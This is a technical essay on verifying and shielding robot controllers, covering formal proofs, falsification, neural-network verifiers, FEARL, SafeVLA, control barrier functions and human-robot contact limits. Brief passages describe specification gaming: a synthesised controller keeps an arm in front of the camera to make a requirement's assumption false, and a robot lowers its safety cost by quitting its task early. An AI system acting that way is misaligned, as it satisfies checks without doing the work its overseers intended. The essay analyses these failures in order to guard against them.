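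A controller can satisfy an "if … then" specification by making the "if" part false. Take the requirement "if the camera keeps finding the face again, the cup arrives". A synthesised controller could hold the arm in front of the camera forever, which makes the assumption false and satisfies the requirement even if the cup never arrives. A human programmer would be unlikely to write such a controller, but the specification doesn't prevent a synthesis program from producing one. The engineer can guard against this by checking whether any of the robot's actions affect the assumptions, and forbidding the actions that do.

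A proof about a controller's design doesn't cover mistakes a programmer makes when writing the code by hand. Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues call the step from a formal model to program code the "last link" and list it among the field's limitations. They cite tools that generate code from formal designs. These tools reduce the risk of mistakes, but the auditor then has to rely on the generator to translate the design correctly.

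### One robot and three methods

The handover study by Webster and colleagues shows what the last link can hide. Their formal model of the robot BERT 2 took about 300 lines. Four of its nine modules represented the person, four the robot and its sensors, and one kept time. The researchers wrote it by hand, while their simulator ran the robot's real control code. Each method missed something that another one found:

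| Fault | Formal model | Simulation | Physical robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot drops the object | Not included at first | 20 of 100 early runs | 3 of 100 grasping trials |
| Sensors miss a person who is ready | 5% per reading, a guess | Absent from early runs | 10 of 98 handovers |
| Control software crashes | Not included at first | 1 of 500 later runs | Not seen |
| Arm exceeds its starting speed limit | No speeds in the model | 63 of 500 later runs | 20 of 98 tests |

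(The paper's text gives 78 violations of the starting speed limit on the physical robot, but its results table lists 78 passes and 20 failures.)

The crash happened when the software that plans the arm's movements didn't respond in time and the control code had no instructions for handling that. A model written by hand from the intended design would be unlikely to contain this omission. The simulated robot dropped the object far too often, partly because the researchers had left the physical properties of the object and the arm at their default values.

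The model checker found no fault in the robot that the other methods missed, but it was the only method that covered every run of its model. It was also quick. On a laptop, building the final model took 69 seconds and checking each requirement took less than a minute, while running 500 simulations one after another, at 69 seconds each, would take almost ten hours.

The researchers' corrections show that a model with accurate numbers can still make wrong predictions. Replacing the guessed sensor error rates with measured ones left the predicted success rate at almost 100%. Limiting the sensors to one reading lowered it to 90.0%, and adding dropped objects and crashes to the model lowered it by the final two points. Almost all of the error came from the model's structure, so an auditor who checked only its numbers would have missed it.

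### Searching for the worst run

BERT 2's simulations never tested its speed limit near people, because the hand never came close enough. Falsification deliberately searches for such situations by looking for inputs that minimize the robustness of an STL formula.

The engineer chooses what may vary, such as when the person leans forward and how fast. A program simulates one combination, computes the robustness and passes it to an optimisation algorithm, which picks the next combination. The search ends when the robustness falls below zero or the time runs out. For the tea arm's distance rule, it might go like this (the numbers are invented):

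| Run | Lean starts after (s) | Lean speed (m/s) | Robustness (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.2 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 12 | 0.2 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.4 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 9 | 0.4 | −0.03 |

The first three runs suggest that leaning in after about eight seconds is the most dangerous, and the fourth suggests that a faster lean is worse. The fifth run is a counterexample that the engineer can replay and study.

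For BERT 2's rule, "if the hand is within 10 cm, its speed is below 250 mm/s", the robustness is the larger of two margins: how far the hand is beyond 10 cm and how far its speed is below 250 mm/s. A run in which the hand is fast but far away passes because of the distance, so the search has to bring the hand closer to lower the robustness. The engineer first has to scale the margins, as with any formula that mixes units.

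Like other kinds of testing, falsification works on systems too complex for a proof but can't show that no violation exists. The search may settle on a combination that is worse than its neighbours and miss a worse one elsewhere. Falsification also needs a margin that shrinks as danger approaches. No distance or speed indicates that a motion planner is about to stop responding, so a search guided by robustness would be no more likely than a random one to find BERT 2's crash.

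The simulator may also have caused the counterexample, as it did most of BERT 2's early dropped objects, so someone should replay it on the physical robot under safe conditions. But a simulator can be useful without being very realistic. Luckcuck cites a study of a robot's field test in which a low-fidelity simulation could reproduce all but one of 33 bugs.

### The dispute over proofs about the physical world

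All of these methods examine a model, and researchers disagree about how much that can establish about a physical machine. They have debated this mainly about advanced AI systems, with robots and vehicles among the examples.

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that developers of high-risk AI systems should supply a world model, a safety specification and a verifier that produces a proof, or at least a bound on the probability of failure, that others can check. They argue that testing alone isn't enough because it can miss serious failures. They point out that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a deeper theory of engineering later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade.

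Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, replies that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. The software on the Perseverance Mars lander came with a guarantee against certain internal bugs, but nobody proved that the lander would land. By one analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions. Self-driving cars don't come with a proof that they won't crash, although such a proof would be worth a great deal of money. Dickson also considers structural engineering but draws the opposite lesson, that engineers' models of buildings and bridges produce estimates, which nobody treats as guarantees.

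The bridge example supports both sides, because theory made bridges much safer without proving that any particular bridge would stand. The two sides still disagree about whether a proof can be worth having when its model is inexact.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a later defence of the proposal, answers that a model can be true without being exact. Its example is a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. If a model covers everything that could really happen, even if it also covers things that couldn't, then anything proved about the model also holds in reality. This is called a sound overapproximation. The tea arm's assumption that a face approaches at no more than 0.5 m/s works this way, since it limits the speed without predicting when or whether the person will move.

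Dalrymple and colleagues propose treating people this way in general. They doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and understandable, so they would have the verifier check the specification against a set of possible behaviours. They also show that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a requirement proved for *n* steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. The tea arm makes 200 decisions in 20 seconds, so with an ε of one in a thousand, the proof supports only 82% confidence per delivery. Reaching 99% would require an ε of about one in 20,000. Someone has to estimate ε from data, so the argument still depends partly on testing.

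Critics of the reply doubted that useful overapproximations exist, and one commenter called the idea "risible". That is too strong for robot arms, because the worst-case regions around a moving person, though large, are small enough for an arm to work beside someone. The same commenter argued that monitoring the system during use, which the reply recommends, would be pointless if the guarantee were real. But the guarantee is conditional, and a monitor can detect when a condition fails. For example, if a face moves faster than 0.5 m/s, the proof no longer applies.

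Another commenter asked how anyone could build a sound overapproximation of human psychology. The reply was a partial concession, describing the method as less suited to problems that depend on what individual people do. For a robot in a home, how much this objection matters depends on the requirement. A limit on how fast a body can move can be used to prevent a moving gripper from hitting a face, without any model of the person's mind. Such a model would be needed to prove that someone will find the robot's approach comfortable.

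Critics and defenders of formal verification disagree less about robots than their titles suggest. Dickson expects it to keep making cars and drones safer by checking approximate models of them. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, also wants to use it alongside other methods and objects mainly to papers that claim too much. The defenders don't promise complete safety.

### Which claims survive

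For the tea arm, the following claims differ in what they need from the world:

| Claim | What has to be true | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| The controller never moves the arm while "lost" is true | The code matches the model | Generate or verify the code |
| The gripper is at rest before the face is within 0.30 m | Limits on face speed, braking, reaction time and sensor error | Measure each one, and monitor them in use |
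| At most 2.2% of deliveries end in contact | The three probabilities are right, and retries are no riskier | Count outcomes, separately for retries |
| The robot can't hurt anyone | The model includes every way to cause harm | Nobody can establish this |
| The person will like the robot | A model of the person's mind | Ask the person |

The first claim is the strongest, because software is a system of symbols. It is also narrow, since "lost" may be false when the camera has mistaken a lampshade for a face. The second claim still holds against Dickson's objection if it is read as a conditional statement, and it is the most valuable kind for an audit because it turns a vague worry into a few measurable quantities. The third is only as reliable as the counts it is based on, and the last two don't hold up as proofs.

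A measurement can also go out of date. Dickson asks how anyone can know that the machine in the room matches the one in the proof. The reply suggests cryptographic checks, which can confirm that the software hasn't changed but can't detect a worn brake. If wear reduces the tea arm's braking from 1.25 to 0.8 m/s², the arm needs to start braking 0.57 m from the face, and the proof no longer covers a controller that still uses 0.50 m. A technician can detect the wear by measuring the stopping distance, which will have grown from 2.5 cm to 3.9 cm.

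## Verifying robots whose behaviour is learned

An engineer can prove properties of the tea arm's braking rule because the rule is a short formula. A learned policy is a neural network with thousands to billions of numerical weights, so a proof has to work through the network's arithmetic. Few researchers have tried this on robots. *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 181 papers from 2007 to 2024 and found only 31 that applied formal methods to a component such as a neural network.

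### Searching for a forbidden output

A neural network passes its inputs through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up with a constant, and applies a fixed function to the sum. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with 0. Given a network *N*, a region of inputs *P* and a set of forbidden outputs *Q*, a verifier asks:

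is there an input *x* in *P* for which *N*(*x*) is in *Q*?

A verifier searches a specified region of inputs for one that makes the network violate a requirement. Any such input it finds is a counterexample. If it proves that none exists, the network meets the requirement everywhere in the region.

Suppose a tiny network sets the tea arm's speed in m/s from its distance *d* to the face in metres:

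speed = ReLU(*d*) − ReLU(*d* − 0.20)

The speed must not exceed 0.25 m/s when *d* is between 0.30 m and 0.50 m. A verifier can put that whole range through the network at once. The first unit gives 0.30 to 0.50 and the second gives 0.10 to 0.30, so the calculated speed, which is their difference, lies between 0 and 0.40 m/s. The true speed is always 0.20 m/s, but the calculated range includes forbidden speeds because the calculation treats the two units as if they varied independently. If the verifier splits the range of *d* into quarters, the calculated speed for each quarter lies between 0.15 and 0.25 m/s, which proves that the robot obeys the limit.

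Splitting soon becomes impractical, since dividing each of 27 inputs into quarters gives 18 million billion boxes. The program α,β-CROWN first bounds each unit by linear functions of the inputs, so in this example *d* cancels out and the answer is exactly 0.20. It splits the problem into cases only when these bounds are too loose. α,β-CROWN came first in the competition described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

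### Why the problem is hard, and what tools can handle

A ReLU unit is on when its input sum is positive and off otherwise. A network with 64 units therefore has up to 2⁶⁴ on/off combinations, or about 18 billion billion. The network is linear within each combination, so each one is easy to check. Verifiers can usually rule out most combinations, but the general verification problem is NP-complete.

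A benchmark in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) shows why. It turns logic puzzles into networks. Solving a puzzle means finding true or false values for its variables that satisfy a list of clauses such as "*a* or not *b* or *c*". Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1. One way to encode that clause is the unit ReLU(1 − *a* − (1 − *b*) − *c*), which gives 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds. Two more units per variable compute ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(2*x* − 1), which is zero only when *x* is 0 or 1. The puzzle has a solution exactly when some input makes all these quantities zero. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, which no known algorithm can do.

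Real networks are often easier to verify than the worst case. One long-standing benchmark has 45 networks that compute how an aircraft should turn to avoid a collision. Each network has five inputs and 300 units. The original checks took between seconds and days, and some never finished. The 2025 competition allowed 116 seconds for each check.

The networks in that competition ranged from about 100 weights to 138 million, but size is a poor guide to difficulty because the region of inputs being checked matters as much. The largest network classifies photographs, and its easiest queries test whether changing a single pixel could change the label. Transformers, the networks VLAs are built on, are harder to verify. The α,β-CROWN team deliberately kept the two vision transformers in its benchmark small, with at most 76,000 weights each, and allowed each pixel to change by only 1/255 of its range.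 Ladner and colleagues still call neural-network verification an open problem.

These queries concern one decision at a time, but each decision affects what the robot senses next. Proving that a robot never hits anyone therefore requires a closed-loop analysis, which follows the network and the robot's motion together over many steps. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compared four tools on 12 such problems. In one, a network with five layers of 20 units controls a car's acceleration, and the tool must check that the car keeps a safe distance for five seconds after the car in front slows down. The controller in another problem has a single layer of 500 units.

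Verifiers also contain bugs. The competition includes networks with hidden counterexamples, so a tool that reports a proof for one of them is probably faulty. Many proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. Before 2026, the competition accepted counterexamples that came within a small tolerance of breaking a rule, so one tool could correctly prove a property that another was credited with refuting. An auditor can reduce this risk by requiring a margin, such as a proof that speed stays within 0.24 m/s when the limit is 0.25 m/s.

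### Why nobody can verify a whole VLA

Even a small VLA such as SmolVLA, whose core has about 256 million weights, is far larger than the transformers in those benchmarks. The verifier also needs a definition of the input region, which faster computers wouldn't provide. For the tea arm, *P* would have to contain every camera image in which the gripper is within 0.30 m of a face, for any person, kitchen and lighting. Nobody knows how to write that as a set of inequalities on pixels. A verifier could check small changes to one photograph, but the result would be of little use for a different photograph.

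A closed-loop proof would also need a model of the camera. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) reports that a wide range of robot positions produces a wide range of images, which leads to loose bounds on the controller's actions.

That leaves developers to verify a small part of the robot's policy, train the whole policy with safety constraints, or rely on tests of the finished robot. An auditor should check which of these a paper means by "verification". *Pre-VLA* (2026), for instance, describes a "runtime verification architecture" for VLAs, but its verifier is a trained network that lets through 2% of invalid actions.

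### FEARL: verifying a small part

*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) presents a design called FEARL that divides the policy in two. A large controller, which can be a VLA, receives the camera image and the instruction and outputs a context signal of 12 to 128 numbers, each between −1 and 1. A small safety module takes this signal and readings from simple sensors, such as laser distances, and chooses the action. The module has two layers of 32 units. In the VLA version it has roughly 2,000 weights, few enough for existing tools to analyse.

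Each safety rule has this form:

for every sensor reading *s* in region *R* and every possible context signal *z*: the module's action for (*s*, *z*) is not forbidden in *R*

One rule for an indoor robot forbids driving forward when the laser readings straight ahead are 0.2 m or less. The rule must hold for every context signal from the VLA. In the part of the region where it holds, the module won't drive into a wall even if the VLA misclassifies the wall as a doorway.

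The verification program, an extended version of ε-ProVe, divides the space of possible inputs into boxes and uses random sampling to look for boxes in which the module obeys all the rules. If more than 0.5% of a box broke a rule, the chance that 3,500 random points would all pass is less than 0.995³⁵⁰⁰, or about 2 in 100 million. In the simulated tests, the target for the whole certificate is 99.99% confidence that at most 0.5% of the certified volume breaks a rule. The paper calls the certified regions provably safe, but this guarantee is weaker than a proof that covers every input.

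When the robot runs, it carries out the chosen action unchanged if the input is in the certified region. For other inputs, a shield checks the action and replaces it if it breaks a rule. Corsi and colleagues tested the design in three simulated settings: a simple two-dimensional arena, an indoor wheeled robot with two controllers, and an outdoor four-legged robot.

| Task | Certified volume | Violation rate: no shield / shield | Task success: no shield / shield | Actions replaced |
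|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | 99.4% | 0% / 0% | 100% / 100% | 0.09% |
| Indoor, custom controller | 78.9% | 1.3% / 0% | 73.1% / 71.3% | 0.12% |
| Indoor, VLA | 91.2% | 2.7% / 0% | 80.1% / 68.2% | 1.13% |
| Outdoor | 82.7% | 1.6% / 0% | 89.6% / 87.2% | 0.74% |

The verification took between 23 seconds and 55 minutes, and developers need to run it only once for each trained module. The shield removed every violation, but it lowered the VLA version's success rate by 11.9 percentage points, even though it replaced only about one action in 90. Those few replacements could have caused the drop by leaving the robot turning back and forth in front of an obstacle until its time ran out, but the paper doesn't establish the cause.

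The team also tested a version on a physical wheeled robot in an area of 2.5 by 1.8 m. Over 18 episodes with the shield, the robot reached its goal 61.1% of the time and never collided. Without the shield, it succeeded equally often but collided in 27.8% of episodes. The difference is promising, but 18 episodes are too few to establish a low collision rate. The controller used a language model and a position tracker instead of a VLA with a camera, so the trial doesn't show that the VLA version works on a real robot.

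The certificate for the physical robot was weaker too. It covered 77.1% of the inputs and used 100 sample points instead of 3,500, with a stated confidence of 97.6% in the same 0.5% limit. By the simple calculation above, 100 clean points support that limit with only 39% confidence, so an auditor should ask how the researchers got 97.6%.

### What the FEARL certificate covers

A certified volume of 91.2% doesn't mean that the robot is certified for 91.2% of the situations it will meet. The percentage gives every combination of inputs equal weight, including combinations that never occur in a real room. The paper's own safety bound takes account of this:

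violation rate ≤ *ρ* × *D* × certified volume

Here *ρ* is the 0.5% error limit, and *D* measures how heavily the robot's time is concentrated in one part of the input space. If the indoor robot with the custom controller met all inputs equally often, *D* would be 1 and the bound would be about 0.4%. But if each of its 11 laser readings stayed within half its range, the robot would use only 1/2,048 of the sensor space, so *D* would be at least 2,048. The bound would then exceed 100%, which guarantees nothing. The evidence for zero violations with the shield therefore comes from the test runs.

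It's also unclear what the indoor percentages are shares of. As written, each indoor rule applies only when two or three neighbouring laser readings are all 0.2 m or less, on a scale that goes up to 3 m. Together, the five rules cover about 1% of the possible readings. No behaviour can break them on the other 99%, so 78.9% is strangely low for a share of the whole space. Either the figure refers to a smaller region, or the program failed to certify much of the space where no rule applies. The outdoor rules cover a quarter of the space. If 82.7% is a share of the whole space, the certificate could cover as little as 31% of the part where a rule applies. An auditor should ask for the certified share of that part.

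Corsi and colleagues suggest that developers aim for a larger certified volume because it leaves less room for the shield to interfere. But volume can be a poor predictor of interference. In the indoor results, the VLA version had the larger certified volume, yet the shield replaced its actions nine times as often as the custom controller's. They acknowledge that the replacement rate also depends on where the robot goes and what it tries to do there.

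The rules themselves leave several gaps for people and furniture:

- The laser readings are 18° apart, or about 6 cm at a distance of 0.2 m. A thin chair leg straight ahead may show up in only one reading. The rule for obstacles ahead needs three short readings, so it wouldn't apply.
- The robot makes a decision every 0.25 s in simulation. Someone walking at 1.6 m/s covers 0.40 m in that time and could reach the robot from outside the 0.2 m zone before its next decision.
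- If there are obstacles close by on both sides, the rules forbid turning left, turning right and driving forward. The robot has no other commands, so the shield has no permitted action to choose.
- On the physical robot, the software treats a missing laser reading as 3 m of clear space. An object that reflects the laser away from the sensor could therefore be invisible to both the module and the shield.

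An auditor can find all four by reading the rules and the sensor code, without running a verifier. A realisability check would detect conflicts like the third.

FEARL also can't express requirements that depend on understanding the scene, such as the paper's example that a robot shouldn't place a glass near the edge of a table. A laser distance reading doesn't identify a glass, or show whether the object nearest the tea arm is a face or a lampshade. The arm could use a face detector as its safety sensor, but the certificate would then depend on an unverified network.

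### Training with safety constraints

Developers can instead train the whole VLA to avoid unsafe behaviour, including behaviour that no simple sensor can detect. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, use a constrained Markov decision process, which adds costs and limits to the usual rewards. The policy should earn as much reward as possible while keeping each expected total cost within its limit:

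maximise E[Σ γᵗ *r*ₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗ *c*ᵢ,ₜ] ≤ *b*ᵢ for every cost *i*

An unsafe action or sequence of actions incurs a penalty of 1. The training algorithm multiplies each penalty by a weight λᵢ and subtracts the result from the reward. In the usual form of this method, the weight rises while the policy exceeds its limit and falls once the policy is within it, so nobody has to guess the right weight in advance.

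The researchers trained and tested the robot in simulated homes, using 150,000 room layouts. They looked for five kinds of hazard: getting stuck in corners, hitting obstacles that had gone out of view, damaging fragile objects near the target, knocking down precariously placed items such as a knife on an edge, and touching dangerous equipment such as a hot stove. The table compares SafeVLA with FLaRe, an earlier method for training robots mainly for task success.

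| Task | Success: FLaRe / SafeVLA | Average safety cost: FLaRe / SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2% / 86.5% | 12.36 / 1.85 |
| Pick up an object | 91.2% / 92.8% | 7.08 / 0.37 |
| Find and fetch an object | 60.5% / 63.7% | 43.36 / 8.08 |

Across the three tasks, total cost fell by 83.58% and success rose slightly. This is strong evidence that constrained training can make a VLA much safer in simulation without making it less useful. But the fetching robot still incurred about eight units of cost per attempt, which would be unacceptable if each unit were a collision with a person.

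The constraint also applies to an average over runs. With a limit of 1, and ignoring the discount γ, a policy could comply by causing no violations in 99 runs and 100 in the next. *VLSA* (2025) objects that such training leaves no explicit mechanism to enforce limits while the robot operates. This is correct, because the penalties influence the policy's weights only during training and nothing checks the limits afterwards.

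*ShieldVLA* (2026) trains a second network to estimate which situations the robot can still recover from. The policy pursues its task in safe situations and concentrates on recovery near unsafe ones. The paper reports a 57% lower safety cost than SafeVLA on average across five benchmarks, and a success rate 13 percentage points higher. The estimate of the safe region is learned and has not been proved correct. A vision-language model produces the training scores by grading behaviour against a rubric, so the estimate may also miss hazards that this model misses.

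A robot can also achieve a low safety cost by stopping before it finishes its task. *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated robot that had to find an apple. Under the original policy, the robot failed, with a safety cost of 23. With a method that checked only whether the next movement looked safe, it stopped early without reaching the apple, with a cost of 3. The paper's method also estimates whether the robot could still finish the task after that movement. With this method, the robot reached the apple with a cost of 11. Across six test settings, the method reduced the average safety cost by 1.9% to 57.5% without retraining the policy.

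Constrained training therefore gives an auditor test results, which apply only to situations like those tested. The auditor should ask for the success rate, the cost, the number of violations of each kind, and the results of the worst runs as well as the average. For a robot near people, the auditor should also ask for a separate count of contacts with people, because the five hazards in SafeVLA concern rooms, objects and equipment.

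A developer could combine the two approaches by training the large controller with constraints and leaving the distance rules to a small verified module. FEARL's design allows this, but Corsi and colleagues didn't test it. They trained their indoor VLA version with an ordinary reward that gave 1 point for reaching the goal and subtracted 0.2 for a collision.

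## Enforcing requirements while the robot runs

A proof about the tea arm applies only while its assumptions hold, and many learned policies have no proof. In both cases the robot needs a program that checks it as it works. A runtime monitor detects and reports when the robot breaks a requirement or an assumption fails. A shield also replaces unsafe actions before the robot carries them out.

Engineers sometimes use the two names interchangeably. *Safety monitors for critical autonomous systems*, a summary of work at the French laboratory LAAS-CNRS, describes "monitors" that can also temporarily restrict a robot or cut its power. An auditor should therefore ask what a component does after it detects a problem.

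### What a monitor can detect

A monitor has data only on the part of a delivery that has already happened, so its verdict can be satisfied, violated or undecided. A single reading of 0.28 m violates the tea arm's distance rule, but no early reading can satisfy it, because the arm could still come too close later. The verdict on the deadline stays undecided until the cup arrives or the 20 seconds run out, unless the monitor can use the arm's top speed to reach a verdict sooner. For example, with 3 seconds left and a top speed of 0.25 m/s, a cup that is still 0.9 m from its place will be late.

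*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) defines a safety specification as one whose every violation shows up after finitely many steps, after which nothing can undo it. A monitor with correct readings can catch every violation of such a rule, but only once it has happened, for example when a gripper is already too close to a person's face. Preventing a violation requires acting earlier. In the paper's example, a car heading for a cliff must slow down long before it reaches the edge.

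### Shields computed from temporal logic

A discrete shield works out in advance which actions leave the robot a way to stay safe. As in synthesis, a program takes a coarse model of the surroundings and deletes states until the robot can always stay among those that remain, which form the winning region *W*. In state *g*, after observing *l*, the shield permits an action *a* only if:

next state (*g*, *l*, *a*) is in *W*

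The policy remains free to choose among the permitted actions, which is why a shield suits a learned policy.

Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate this with a water tank that must never run dry or reach 100 litres. Up to 2 litres per second flow in while the valve is open, and the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change. The shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres. It also opens the valve before the tank gets too low. The program solves a game with only 602 states, because the model leaves out everything irrelevant to the rule, such as the heater's energy use.

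The engineer can place the shield before the policy, where it lists the safe actions the policy can choose from, or after it, where it replaces unsafe choices. The second placement works with a finished policy, such as a VLA that someone else trained. If the robot trains with this kind of shield, the shield has to stay on afterwards. The policy may have learned to choose unsafe actions because the shield always corrected them.

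The guarantee depends on the coarse model covering everything the real surroundings can do. The construction counts any observation that contradicts the model as a win for the robot, and from then on the shield permits every action. Suppose the tea arm's model lets the face move at most one grid cell per step. If the person lunges two cells in one step, a shield built this way stops restricting the arm just when the person needs protection. An engineer can add a monitor that detects the contradiction and triggers a separate fallback, and an auditor should check that both are in place.

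### Control barrier functions

For continuous motion, a control barrier function turns a requirement into a limit on the robot's command at each moment. The engineer chooses a function *h* that is positive while the robot has some margin and zero at the limit. For the tea arm's distance rule, *h* = *d* − 0.30. The robot may carry out a command only if:

rate of change of *h* ≥ −*γh*

The constant *γ* sets how quickly the margin may shrink. A larger margin may shrink faster, and a margin of zero may not shrink at all. With *γ* = 2 per second, if an arm always reduces its margin as fast as allowed, the margin halves about every 0.35 s and never reaches zero.

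The distance shrinks at the arm's approach speed plus the person's own, so the condition for the tea arm becomes:

approach speed ≤ 2 × (*d* − 0.30) − person's closing speed

Suppose the person leans in at 0.4 m/s. When the arm is 0.8 m away, it may approach at up to 2 × 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.6 m/s. At 0.5 m, the limit is zero. At 0.4 m, the limit is 2 × 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.2 m/s, so the arm must retreat at 0.2 m/s or faster.

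If the policy's command breaks the condition, the filter solves a small optimisation problem, called a quadratic program, to find the nearest command that meets it. The calculation requires the distance, the person's speed and a model of how each command changes *h*. *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (2026) lists several recent filters of this general kind on humanoid robots. One took the obstacle positions from an Apple Vision Pro headset instead of the robot's own sensors, and another assumed the geometry of the surroundings was already known.

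A larger *γ* lets the robot get closer before the filter acts. With *γ* = 10, the arm could still approach at 0.6 m/s from 0.4 m away, and would have to brake very hard a moment later. Even *γ* = 2 can require more braking than the arm is capable of. If the arm and the person are 0.8 m apart and closing at a combined 1.0 m/s, the tea arm's speed limit falls by 2 m/s every second, but its brakes can slow it by only 1.25 m/s every second. The simple condition assumes that the arm can follow any speed limit immediately.

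*Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by including the braking in *h*, which is the smallest distance predicted between the robot and the person during a full stop, minus the 0.25 m minimum. The prediction uses the person's measured speed and acceleration, and the robot updates it 500 times a second.

They compared their filters with a standard industrial one in simulated runs of 15,000 seconds, using recorded human movement. The standard filter, which assumes that the person keeps approaching at a constant speed and can only slow the arm along its path, completed 41 laps of a pick-and-place task. A simple barrier filter completed 994, but the arm strayed far from its path while avoiding the person, and in a real workshop it could have hit something else.

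A second version lets the arm slow down along its path as well as dodge. It reduced the average path error by 63% in simulation and by about half on a real arm. The paper attributes this partly to a limit on how far each joint may stray, but its parameter table sets that limit at 4.43 radians (about 254°) for the first two joints. A limit that wide hardly restricts them, so the improvement probably came from slowing down. An auditor should ask whether the figure is a misprint before relying on the limit to keep an arm away from a wall.

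### Hamilton–Jacobi reachability

A barrier function that an engineer picks by hand may be too cautious, or may require movements the robot can't make. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability computes the best possible function from the robot's physical limits. Its value *V*(*x*) is the smallest margin that will occur from state *x* if the robot responds in the best possible way and the person moves in the worst. The shield lets the policy control the robot while *V* is positive and switches to the best response when *V* falls to zero.

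For the tea arm, suppose the person never leans in faster than 0.4 m/s and the arm can retreat at least that fast. The arm's best response is to brake at 1.25 m/s² and then reverse until it retreats as fast as the person advances. If it starts at approach speed *v*, the gap shrinks by (*v* + 0.4)²/(2 × 1.25) in the meantime, so:

*V* = *d* − 0.30 − (*v* + 0.4)²/2.5

At 0.8 m and 0.6 m/s, *V* is 0.10 m. The arm is still safe, even though it can't brake as fast as the simple barrier condition requires. It has to respond by 0.70 m. At 0.25 m/s, it can wait until about 0.47 m.

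Few robots are simple enough for a formula like this. In general, a program has to solve an equation for *V* over the whole state space:

min{ *ℓ*(*x*) − *V*(*x*), max over *u* of min over *w* of ∇*V*(*x*) · *f*(*x*, *u*, *w*) } = 0

Here *ℓ* is the present margin, *u* is the robot's command, *w* is the person's movement and *f* is the resulting rate of change of the state. Neither term may be negative, and at least one must be zero, so either the present margin is already the smallest one or the best response is just enough to stop *V* from falling.

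The program needs the robot's full dynamics and limits on both *u* and *w*. It usually solves the equation on a grid, and as with synthesis, an arm with six joints has far too many combinations of positions and speeds for this to work. Some researchers train a neural network to approximate *V* instead, but the guarantee then holds only if someone verifies the network.

### A shield for robot arms, tested around people

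Thumm and Althoff's shield ensures that an arm that starts at rest always has a checked way to stop, so it doesn't need a safe region computed in advance. In each control cycle, the shield adds a complete braking movement to the next step of the policy's plan and checks whether any part of the person could touch the arm before it comes to rest. The arm takes the step if no contact is possible, and otherwise follows the braking movement from the last plan that passed.

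*A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* presents the successor, SARA shield, which allows contact below limits on kinetic energy. For blunt contact, the limit is 0.49 J for a hand and 0.11 J for a face. A tea arm with a moving mass of 4 kg carries 0.125 J at 0.25 m/s, which exceeds the limit for a face. However, the draft industrial standard that the paper cites has a mode that treats any contact below 0.25 m/s as safe. The shield also checks whether the arm could trap a body part. If the person can move away, it can permit more energy for sharp tools.

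The researchers recorded six people doing five tasks, such as building a tower of blocks, within the arm's workspace. They then simulated how far an arm would get through its own task next to these movements, compared with an arm that had no shield:

| Method | Average progress, blunt gripper |
|---|---|
| Stop whenever anyone is within 1.17 m of the base | 6.8% |
| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 38.5% |
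| Stop before any possible contact | 59.2% |
| SARA shield, treating every contact as trapping | 82.3% |
| SARA shield | 92.6% |

The arm stood still during the recordings, so nobody was reacting to it. In a live test with a moving arm, SARA shield reached 93.7%, compared with 55.9% for stopping before contact. This suggests that the gain doesn't depend on the arm being still. Both tests used a motion-tracking system to locate people, which few kitchens have.

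The tests of the contact limits used a force gauge and a pendulum instead of a person. The arm struck the gauge five times for each combination of four gripper shapes and five body parts, and none of the 100 impacts exceeded its limit. The arm also struck the pendulum 150 times, and the pendulum never swung with more energy than the limit. The pendulum result is weaker than the paper suggests, because the arm may have carried more energy than it transferred to the pendulum.

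An engineer can also use the energy limits without running the shield. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) applied them to the trajectories of a factory robot and found a peak energy of 0.295 J, below the limits for hands, arms and torso. The analysis didn't cover the face, and 0.295 J is almost three times the limit for the face.

### Safe-ROS

A shield protects people only if the robot's other software can't override it. Industrial safety engineers therefore prefer a separate safety system with its own sensors and computer. Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) adapted this idea in *Safe-ROS* for the Robot Operating System (ROS), which many robots use to connect their software components. They tried it on a four-wheeled robot for inspecting nuclear sites, with the single requirement that the robot stop immediately if it detects an obstacle within 5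 cm.

The safety component is a program with a single rule, which requests a stop when an obstacle registers as too close. A second program normally passes speed commands from the navigation software to the wheels, but replaces them with zero while a stop request is active.

The researchers used a model checker to prove a property of the safety component and a theorem prover to check a hand-written model of the second program. In a laboratory, they then moved cones and barrels into the robot's path, and the robot stopped every time it detected one within the threshold. The paper doesn't give the number of trials.

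The model checker proved a weaker property than the requirement. It can't handle explicit times, so "immediately" became "eventually". The property also concerns the component's beliefs: if it believes an obstacle is too close, it eventually believes the robot has stopped. A robot that rolls on for a metre could satisfy this property, so someone still has to measure the stopping distance.

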